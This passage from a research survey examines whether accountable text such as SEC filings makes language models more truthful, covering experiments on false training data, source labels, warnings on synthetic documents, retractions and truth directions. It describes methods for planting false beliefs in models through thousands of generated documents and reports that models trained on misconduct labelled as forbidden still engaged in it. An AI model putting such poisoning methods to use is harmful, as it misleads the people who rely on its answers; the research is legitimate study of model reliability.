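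*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses the same raw text as next-token prediction but adds a reward for good continuations. A small model averaged 57.6 on a group of factuality tests after continued pretraining with a reward for factuality. It averaged 43.6 with a reward for general quality and 38.0 with a reward for safety, even though the safety reward produced the highest safety score of the three. A model can evidently become safer without becoming more factual, so the fall in toxicity after training on filings is weak evidence about truthfulness. Even the models rewarded for factuality scored only about 25% on the version of TruthfulQA used to test Galactica.

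### Random errors and shared ones

Other experiments have varied the truth of the training text directly. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. They wrote both versions in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose, and continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

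| False share of the training text | False answers afterward |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically another 25–35% of answers matched neither version, so after an even mixture the true and false answers were similarly common. This is roughly what would happen if a model gave answers in proportion to how often they appear in its training text. Often a model gave the same answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a few steps. For a while it could also defend the new answer, for example by explaining that helium has four protons.

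Hardly any of this showed up in TruthfulQA scores. On that benchmark and a second one for alignment, six of the eight comparisons with the original model showed no significant change. Scores also stayed stable when the model was trained on the true versions alone. So a developer couldn't conclude from an unchanged TruthfulQA score that training on accountable text had left what the model states as fact unchanged. It would be better to test the model on claims that the new text confirms or contradicts, and separately on subjects the text never mentions.

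In these experiments, each fact had a single false alternative, which was the same in every document. This consistency matters because the models in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments generally showed no preference for the truth when the errors followed one rule. When the errors were random, his model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions.

By the usual measure, which counts how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer, the same model scored 87% rather than 59%. That measure can be misleading when there are many possible errors. With twelve, about the average in these problems, a model that only matches the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. It wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable as the correct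 one. Krestnikov had relied on such comparisons in an earlier version of the paper, and withdrew three of its claims after he added up the probability of all the wrong solutions.

When the models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 53% of 500 test problems, while those trained with a consistent false rule solved 36%. The models did no better with consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the original version only 46–49% of the time.

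Errors can also vary predictably. In another experiment, the wrong answer depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn. Models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters gave the correct solutions 43–45% of the combined probability, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one that the rule produced, and it is unclear from the results whether they had moved toward the false answers or had only become less sure of the true ones.

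This matters for accountable text because auditors and editors are best at removing random errors. Misplaced decimal points differ from one report to the next, so a model would partly filter them out even if no auditor caught them. But auditors don't object to outdated land values, because every company follows the same accounting rule. The gaps left by unpublished drug trials and the warnings that companies copy from one another are just as consistent. And if executives exaggerate more after a bad quarter, a model can learn that pattern.

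Testimony may be better in this respect. Ten witnesses who misremember a car will probably misremember it differently, unless a lawyer or a news report has suggested the same wrong answer to all of them.

Even so, 59% is not much more than 50%, so a model still gains when someone removes random errors before training.

### What else changes with the mix

None of these experiments varied only the penalty an author faced. Filings differ from web pages in many other ways, and any of them could affect a truthfulness score.

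Topic is the most obvious confounder in comparing filings with web pages. TruthfulQA includes questions about finance and law, so a model trained on filings could do better on those just by knowing more about the subjects. Date also matters. Longpre and colleagues found that models do worse on material from years far from those of their training text, even after fine-tuning on newer material. Models trained on filings from 1996 to 2023 and on a recent sample of web pages could therefore perform differently even if the writers were equally careful.

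Formality may be harder to rule out as an explanation. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models that had learned conflicting claims favored the more formally written version. If that holds generally, a false claim in legal prose would mislead a model more than the same claim in a forum post, and a model trained on filings might become more truthful because the true claims it learned were written formally.

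Repetition changes how much a model can learn from a given amount of text. In *BeanCounter*, near-duplicate documents supply 23% of the tokens in 8-Ks and about 9% in annual and quarterly reports. A billion tokens of 8-Ks can therefore contain noticeably less information than a billion tokens of those reports. An experimenter who didn't remove the duplicates could mistake the effect of this difference for an effect of the penalty.

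Adding new text to a training mixture also reduces the share of old text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer now tests a source before adding it to the main training run, by training small models on half new source and half the mixture from the previous large run. This makes the source's effect easy to see. But a model tested this way on filings would be trained on only half as much of everything else, so if it got worse at medicine, the cause might be the reduction in medical text. Half is also a far larger share than filings would normally have in a full training run.

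Continued pretraining can weaken some of a model's knowledge even when the new text is accurate. *PretrainRL* (2026) tested ordinary continued pretraining as a way to teach a model rare facts. The training strengthened the model's knowledge, but it also lowered the probability the model assigned to the answers in a dataset drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. *PretrainRL* attributes the drop to the extra weight on rare facts, which can suppress other knowledge. A fair test of training on filings would therefore compare it with training on an equal amount of other text that is new to the model, not with the original model.

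### The same event told twice

The best way to deal with most of these differences is to find cases where the same people described the same event under different penalties. Public companies produce such cases several times a year. In November 2014, Progenics Pharmaceuticals announced its quarterly results in a press release, excerpted in *BeanCounter*. The company reported revenue of $41.7 million, up from $0.9 million a year earlier, and explained that $40 million of it was a single payment from a partner after a drug was approved. The chief executive spoke of "extraordinary progress" and a "remarkable medication". The company also had to file a quarterly report on the same three months, and the chief executive had to certify it.

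An experimenter could collect thousands of such pairs, train one copy of a model on the releases and another on the reports, and compare the two. Topic, speaker and date would be nearly the same in both. *BeanCounter* has enough text for this, with about 12 billion tokens of quarterly reports and even more of 8-Ks, which often carry press releases. But companies can be sued over press releases too, so the experiment would only compare a larger penalty with a smaller one.

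Several other pairs would be worth collecting, although each has its own problems.

| Pair | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Press release and quarterly report | Company, period, executives | Formality, length, choice of facts |
| Press interview and sworn testimony | Speaker, event | Lawyers' questions, time since the event |
| University press release and scientific paper | Research team, result | Technical detail, who wrote the text |
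| Annual reports before and after executives had to certify them | Company, type of document | Year, other reforms |

The annual reports are appealing because their format barely changes. Executives certified a company's report for 2003 under the new law, but not its report for 2001. In the meantime, however, the Enron scandal had made auditors and investors more suspicious, and the same law had tightened the supervision of auditors, so those changes could explain any improvement instead.

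For the press releases, style is the main difference left. To separate its effect from that of content, a language model could rewrite every release in the style of a quarterly report and every report in the style of a release, which would give four sets of text including the originals. The likely cause would be content if models trained on the reports' content did better in both styles, or style if models trained on text in the report style did better regardless of where its content came from. The rewriting would have to preserve each hedge and omission, because a penalty changes those as well as the facts stated.

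The experimenter would then test all the models on subjects that neither kind of document covers, such as medicine and history, and score both their answers and their confidence. The experimenter would need to repeat the runs, since Wen and colleagues found that how a model generalizes can change from one saved version to the next.

The experiment would need a modest amount of computing time. Ponnock's runs on 400 million tokens took less than ten hours each on a single graphics processor. At that rate, ten runs on each of the four sets would take about 400 hours, roughly what Wang and Levy used for their two models and all the tests.

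## Whether models learn which sources to trust

Accountable text could have a large effect despite its small share of the training data if models gave it more weight than other text. Take again the falsehood in 40% of ordinary mentions and 10% of accountable ones, with a tenth of all mentions accountable. If each accountable mention counts as much as w ordinary ones, a model that matches frequencies gives the false answer at a rate of

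error = (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × w × 10%) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × w)

If accountable and ordinary mentions count equally (w = 1), the error is 37%, as before. Counting each accountable mention twice lowers it only to 34.5%. The error would fall to 20%, half the rate in ordinary text, only if each accountable mention counted as much as 18 ordinary ones.

A model might not give reliable sources extra weight because it can't tell which sources are reliable, or because it can tell but still learns equally from all of them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a recent benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these two failures. The benchmark also points to a weakness of rating each source as a whole, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. For example, a certified annual report deserves more trust on revenue than on customer satisfaction.

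### Random tags for good and bad sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn to favor a source from ordinary training alone. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on two kinds of short document: questions and answers about an alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen), and "definitions", which linked an alias to a name.

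Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc described somebody who lived in the UK. Because the tags were random, the model could learn which one to trust only by comparing documents.

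In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases for new people, without questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But when later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

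A likely part of the explanation is that the first stage changed how far each training step spreads. Training on a definition d moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on d. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the loss on a related question q then falls by about

step size × (gradient of the loss on d · gradient of the loss on q)

When the gradients for a definition and its question point the same way, their product is large, and learning the definition also teaches the model to answer the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for their questions even before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. It isn't clear what causes this alignment. Training on more examples at a time weakened the effect, as one theory predicts, but it also made the model worse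 at the whole task.

The model probably doesn't keep a record of where it learned each fact. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained on the model's activations from when it answered a question about an alias could not identify which tag had introduced that alias. So a model may learn less from a bad source without being able to report later that the source was bad.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect in current models, which are far larger. However, the task also depends on facts about famous people, such as that Socrates never lived in the UK, and larger models have learned more of these facts.

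Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third tag that first appeared in the second stage. On the direct questions about names, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust a source, because a model that trusted one source and distrusted another should treat an unknown one as something in between. The researchers had no explanation for the result. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

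Trusting a source can also mislead a model when the source is wrong. In another version of the experiment, each tag correctly indicated reliability for 95% of the people and was misleading for the rest. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct ones with the usually unreliable tag, even though other documents in its training data contradicted the wrong ones. If models came to trust company filings in the same way, a fraudulent filing would mislead them more than a fraudulent blog post would.

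The effect on the direct questions disappeared when the tag came at the end of the definition. A language model processes text from left to right, so a label at the end can't affect how it processes the text before it. In an annual report, the words "Form 10-K" are at the top, while the executives' certifications are attached at the end. If either has an effect, it is more likely to be the heading.

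### Web addresses as labels

Developers can add a source label to each document instead of relying on the model to notice such signs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version on synthetic data. They trained models on text that was about seven-eighths junk, though each piece of useful knowledge still appeared 100 times. When the junk looked like real knowledge, the models stored much less of the useful knowledge. Adding a special token to the useful documents partly reversed this loss. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested adding web addresses such as wikipedia.org to all pretraining text, because their models could detect on their own which sites were rich in knowledge.

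As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, usefulness in this experiment depended on how often documents discussed a subject, not on whether they agreed with other documents, so "useful" did not mean "true".

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, called MeCo, puts the site's address at the top of each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. The model reads the address but isn't trained to predict it. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and tested them on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

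| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Standard, 160 billion tokens of selected text | 56.0% | 37.8% |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| MeCo, 160 billion tokens | 56.7% | 38.5% |

On average, the labels helped as much as 50% more text did. The gain on TruthfulQA, the only direct measurement of truthfulness in this group of studies, was only 3.3 points and came from one training run of each kind, so it could be chance. Training on more or better text produced most of that gain.

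Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping related documents. That is encouraging for accountable text, because a label like "sec.gov" could help even if the model hadn't already learned what it stands for. But an address can group documents that should be kept apart. Everything in *BeanCounter* comes from the same government website, so labeling by address would put certified reports together with uncertified press releases. A journal's address likewise covers both sound and retracted papers. A developer who cared about accountability would do better to label filings by form type, and to mark the furnished sections of a Form 8-K separately.

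Putting a web address in the prompt can also change a trained model's answers. The MeCo model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with factmonster.com, the address of a trivia site. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The model had evidently linked addresses with kinds of text, as the persona hypothesis would predict. However, most users won't put an address in their questions.

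Later experiments found narrower benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Adding each page's full web address improved test scores, but adding its topic or a 0-to-5 rating of its educational quality did not. When each test question came with five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for the standard model. Without examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo and saw no gain, perhaps because their data and testing method were different.

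A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the quality labels had been too coarse. Labels using the training set's three quality levels again made no difference. Scores at least ten times finer sped up training about as much as web addresses did, although using both was no better than using neither. A label with only two values, "accountable" and "not accountable", would be coarser still. None of the benchmarks in either study measured truthfulness.

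*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) shows why short prompts might be a problem. The researchers generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Labels revealed none, some or all of the choices, and half of the training sentences had no label. The researchers gave the models the beginning of a sentence without a label and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

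| Choices revealed by the labels | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

A model that usually gets a detailed label has less practice at working out the grammar from a few words, so it fails when given a short prompt and no label. It catches up with a longer prompt, and models trained with partial labels then do slightly better than the one trained with none. Detailed source labels might therefore help least with short, unlabeled questions to a chatbot, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. However, real language gives more clues than these grammars do, and later training would probably teach a model to handle short questions.

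### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Without labels, a model may favor statements written in a certain style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the earlier work that Krestnikov cited on formal writing, tested this with invented biographies. The researchers made up 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. They wrote one version in one style and the other in a second, with five wordings of each, and fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on both. They then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from each version. The table shows how often it preferred the first style.

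| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers was just as strong when the test sentences read like a novel, so it did not depend on the wording of the test. Larger Pythia models showed a stronger preference, and the preference for newspapers over social media reached 77.3% in the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

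This preference helps accountable text, most of which is formal and well spelled, but it is much too weak to overcome dilution. Both versions had the same number of mentions, so if a newspaper mention had counted as much as 18 social media mentions, the model would have given the newspaper's facts about 95% of the probability and preferred them nearly every time.

Style is also a poor guide to accountability, since fraudulent reports and fabricated papers are as formal as honest ones.

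Li and colleagues think models favor formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography with the name of one newspaper. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one group's version or the other's. When these supported both groups equally, the model favored neither. When they supported the first group nine times as often as the second, the model also favored the first group's facts about people who had no extra biographies. It could even learn to favor issues of a single newspaper numbered below 1,000 over those numbered above.

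The model's preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when both had equal support and reversed when novels had nine times as much, so the preference doesn't seem to be fixed. The position of the source name also mattered, as in the experiments with random tags. When the name came at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations did not distinguish the two groups of newspapers.

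If this explanation holds for pretraining, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test, models learn to trust sources that agree with the majority. This is usually sensible because true statements outnumber false ones on most subjects. It fails for popular misconceptions, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make an unreliable source seem reliable.

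If models learn to trust sources that agree with other text, corrections may not be the most valuable accountable text. A retraction notice contradicts the paper it retracts and everyone who still cites it, so a collection of such notices would disagree with most other text on nearly every page, and a model might learn to distrust it. Expert testimony or a medical reference book would fare better, because they usually agree with other text and only occasionally contradict popular belief. A developer who wants a model to learn from corrections should probably mix them with plenty of uncontroversial statements from the same source.

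### Documents marked as false

All these effects are matters of degree. In the experiment with random tags, the model still learned something from the definitions with the unreliable tag. A harder test is whether a model still comes to believe a document after reading that the document is false.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training, the model used the higher temperature in recipes and in code for a smart oven. It also usually defended such claims when another model argued against them.

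The researchers then rewrote the documents to look more or less credible. The model came to believe the claims equally strongly whether they were attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. Clear repetition of the claim and consistency between documents had much larger effects. This suggests that a respected name does little by itself to make a model believe accountable text.

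Next, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. These warnings reduced the model's belief in obviously wrong claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model easily spotted the warnings when it was shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, yet training on those documents still changed what it believed.

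Harry Mayne and colleagues studied this effect further in May 2026 and named it Negation Neglect. One false claim they tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Penman (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Goggles* that models came to believe this even though strongly worded statements before and after each document identified the story as imaginary. The effect also extended to behavior. Models trained on examples of misconduct labeled as forbidden engaged in it nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without the label.

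Penman ran his own tests with Qwen3-8B, using two of these claims and two sets of invented subjects. After training, he measured how often the model's answers treated the planted content as false.

| Subject | No warnings | Documents marked as fictional |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran as Olympic champion | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

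The warnings gave no reliable protection, and in the dentist's case the model was more credulous with them than without.

The way models are trained helps explain this. A model can predict the documents equally well by learning that Sheeran won the race or by learning that documents with a certain warning describe him as winning. The second is more complicated, and nothing in the documents rewards the model for learning it. Mayne and colleagues found that models can reach a state in which they take the warning into account, but that further training on the same documents moves them out of it. Penman suggests that the warning's length may also matter. A 20-token warning on a 500-token document makes up only 4% of the text.

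One kind of label did work in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. They trained the model on conversations, each starting with an instruction that the claims were false and the model must pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model did not believe the claims. Slocum and colleagues think the model attached the falsehoods to a role it was playing, which fits the persona account. The same instruction worked less well on ordinary documents.

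Models use warnings better when the warning and the document are both in the prompt, but even then they often fail to ignore unreliable text. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two texts and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. With Reddit as the unreliable source and Britannica, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia as the reliable one, the Reddit text influenced 57–87% of the summaries by four models, including o3, then among OpenAI's strongest. Newer models may well do better.

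### Retracted papers and denied allegations

Many publishers put "RETRACTED" at the start of a withdrawn paper's title. The experiments on warnings suggest that this would not stop a model from learning the paper's claims, because most retracted findings are plausible and the rest of the paper still presents them as true. The notice explaining the problem is usually a separate and much shorter document. Copies made before the retraction have no mark, and most later citations don't mention that the paper was retracted.

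Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 of the retracted papers that had received the most attention on social media. All were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model received the title and abstract, without any mark of the retraction, and had no web access.

| Model | Retracted papers it identified |
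|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

The models had learned about some retractions. They wrongly called an ordinary paper retracted in only about one answer in a thousand, and all three identified the same 14 retracted papers, whereas independent guesses would have coincided on fewer than one. They were much less reliable on the details. Gemma 3 correctly identified a famous superconductivity paper as retracted, but gave fabricated data as a reason. The journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

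When a model wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. It may have checked only that text, and a different prompt might have led it to recall more. Judging the papers on their merits would not have helped, because in a follow-up test on ordinary published articles, all three models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of them, and Gemma 3 did so in nearly every one.

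Thelwall asked about the retraction, not the finding, and a model might know that a journal withdrew a paper but still repeat its result. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 answers confidently without accounting for later retractions. A chatbot with web search can look up a paper's status, but it may not do so.

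Legal text may be even harder for a model to learn from correctly. In a US civil case, the plaintiff's complaint sets out each allegation in detail, often over dozens of pages. In its formal answer, the defendant may say only that it denies the allegations in paragraph 12. Someone who reads both documents can match the denial to the allegations, but a model that trains on them at different times gets a detailed story from one and, from the other, a denial that doesn't repeat what is being denied.

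Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim might help, as in "the company did not bribe the minister". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by training a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who the alias was, but not when asked about that person's life, such as where they lived. This suggests that even a plain "not" may affect how well a model learns a fact more than it affects the conclusions the model draws from that fact.

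A developer could go further and rewrite documents so that every sentence stating a claim also gives the claim's status. "The drug reduced deaths by 30%" would become "a paper that the journal later retracted reported that the drug reduced deaths by 30%". Bengio and colleagues' design similarly rewrites nearly every claim as a record that somebody made it. The experiments on warnings are a reason to include that record with each claim, not just at the top of the document.

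### Whether pretraining is different

The evidence on warnings comes from fine-tuning, and pretraining might teach a model more about them. Slocum and colleagues trained each model on thousands of documents about one claim, all with much the same warning. Nothing else in the new text showed that the claim was false, so treating it as false would not have helped the model predict that text. In pretraining, the word "retracted" appears with thousands of different findings, and other documents often show that those findings were wrong. Pretraining is therefore closer to the first stage of the experiment with random tags, where other documents showed which definitions were correct and the model learned to treat the tags differently.

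However, Llama 3.3 had already been through pretraining and understood the warnings when asked about them. Pretraining had still not taught it to discount documents labeled false when it trained on plausible claims. Similarly, Thelwall's models had presumably been trained on many real retractions but still missed most of the famous ones. Slocum and colleagues found that a false belief typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to form. Few retracted papers have their claims repeated in that many documents, so warnings might work better for them.

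A developer could settle much of this by pretraining small models from scratch on text that includes many invented findings. The developer would mark half of the false findings as retracted and vary how often other documents confirm that the marked findings are wrong. If the models learned to doubt new findings marked as retracted, retraction notices would be more useful than the fine-tuning results suggest.

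### Changing the training step instead of the text

Penman's own solution uses a set of small networks, called Goggles, to adjust the gradients while a model trains on a document, without changing the text. The Goggles are trained separately to make the model treat a document's content as fictional. As the target, Penman shows the original model a document along with a statement that it is fiction, and records its answers to questions about the content. The Goggles learn to produce a model that gives similar answers without seeing the statement.

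Once trained, the Goggles worked on new documents that contained no warnings. Models trained through them treated the story about Sheeran as false in 94% of answers, the one about the dentist in 76%, the one about the novelists in 89% and those about the other invented subjects in 94%. Their scores on general benchmarks did not fall measurably. The models still learned what the documents contained, but described it as fiction.

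A second version taught the model to attribute the content to a named source, a fictitious safety test by the research organization Redwood Research. The model cited this source in 79% of answers that treated the dentist as invented, compared with 10% for the Sheeran questions, many of which didn't mention the false claim. It never cited the source in answers to neutral questions. A developer could perhaps use the same method to teach a model that a company had certified a figure, or that an anonymous promoter had posted it.

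However, Penman has tested only labels that mark content as false. The tests used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and training changed only a small set of added weights. Each new label takes about 12 hours of training on 16 high-end graphics processors. A label such as "certified" would also be harder to teach than "fictional", because the model would have to treat most of the labelled text as true while still associating it with whoever vouched for it.

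## What the truth direction inside a model tracks

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by what it wrote or by the probabilities it gave to different answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, as in the persona experiments. In many models, the activations for true and false statements differ in a consistent way, called the truth direction. If accountable text taught a model a general habit of separating truth from falsehood, the truth direction would be a good place to look for it. But the direction may track something else that tends to accompany truth, such as familiar wording.

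### Finding the direction and steering along it

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents every token by a list of 4,096 numbers. To find a truth direction, researchers give the model statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the list h at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used the simplest method, which takes the difference between two averages:

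t = average h over true statements − average h over false statements

A linear probe then scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along such a direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, let the probe learn its own weights w from the labeled statements:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − average h))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (4, 1) and false ones (2, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the second number has no effect. A new statement at (3.8, 6) is 0.8 above the overall average of 3 on the first number. Using the difference as w gives σ(2 × 0.8), or 83%.

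The usual score for a probe is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backward.

Steering uses the same direction to change an answer. The researcher adds t to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model is working:

new h = h + λt, with λ = 1 or −1

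Du and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label statements as true or false and measured how far steering moved its probabilities toward the opposite answer. On six sets of statements, steering moved the pretrained model's probabilities 61–83% of the possible distance. The direction can therefore affect the model's answers, which a probe alone can't show. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that with enough random features, a probe can recover almost any smooth property, whether or not the model represents it in a simple way.

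Researchers first reported such probes in 2022 and 2023. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that linear probes trained on one topic also worked on others. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier, nonlinear probes failed on statements containing "not". In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained such failures with two directions, one that tracks truth and another that reverses when a sentence is negated.

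### Why prediction might reward a truth bit

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues suggest why a model trained only to predict text might form a truth direction. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. The persona experiments relied on truthful writers having recognizable features, but this explanation does not.

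To test it, Ravfogel and colleagues built a miniature world in which every training example has four tokens:

subject x, attribute y, subject x′, attribute y′

An example might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from a list of A attributes. One hidden bit, T, therefore determines whether the whole example is true, and nothing in the style reveals it.

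Consider how well a model can predict the last token, measuring its surprise in bits. If it ignores T and A is large, it gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list. Its surprise is then

- −log₂ ρ on a true example
- log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) on a false example

A model that has memorized the facts can check the first pair and so infer T, because a random attribute from a long list is almost never correct. Its surprise is 0 on a true example and log₂ A on a false one, since no model can predict a random draw. Averaging over true and false examples and subtracting, the log₂ A terms cancel, which leaves

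benefit of knowing T = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Ignoring T increases the average loss by the binary entropy of ρ, the share of examples that are true. At ρ = 0.9, the increase is 0.15 bits on each true example and 3.32 bits on each false one, an average of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

| True share of examples | Benefit of the truth bit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
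| 98% | 0.14 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues drew evidence from real text, using a dataset of labeled mentions of events, which they describe as news articles. About 2.1% of the mentions were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. This actually happened 0.09% of the time, about twice as often.

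But "certain-false" means only that the text presents an event as not having happened, as in "the army did not attack", which may well be a true statement. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the labels in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event only from the text. The articles also come from Wikipedia rather than the news. They are part of *MAVEN*, a collection of 4,480 documents (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The result therefore shows that events that didn't happen tend to appear together in the same encyclopedia articles. An article about a canceled tournament, for example, would naturally mention several.

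The hypothesis is still plausible, and company filings may be a better example than Wikipedia. A filing that invents revenue will usually misstate profit too, while most other filings misstate neither.

Results from a real model, Llama 3 8B, also give indirect support. The model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct ending of a factual sentence after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering it along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. The model may have learned in pretraining that false statements tend to appear together, or it may have been continuing the pattern in its prompt.

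### First the facts, then the distinction

In the miniature world, models learned in two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was wrong. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, when the model had processed nearly a million examples, only about 10,000 of them false. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

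The direction depends on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each list of activations to a fixed length. The model learns to add the attribute it predicts for the first subject and subtract the one stated in the text. These cancel if they match, but otherwise both remain and make the list longer. Suppose the part of the list that points to the second answer has length 1. In a true example where the attributes cancel completely, rescaling leaves that part at 1. If the remaining attributes in a false example double the list's total length, rescaling halves that part to 0.5. The model therefore gives the second answer a higher probability after a true statement than after a false one.

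The same difference in length lets a linear probe separate true examples from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in the simplest version of the model, no linear probe could do this at the first attribute without normalization.

Small models trained on ordinary sentences about one kind of fact, such as where people work, went through the same two phases. The pattern was less clear in checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B, a larger model trained on the Pile. In that test, the probe was used to classify whether the statements before a sentence were true or false.

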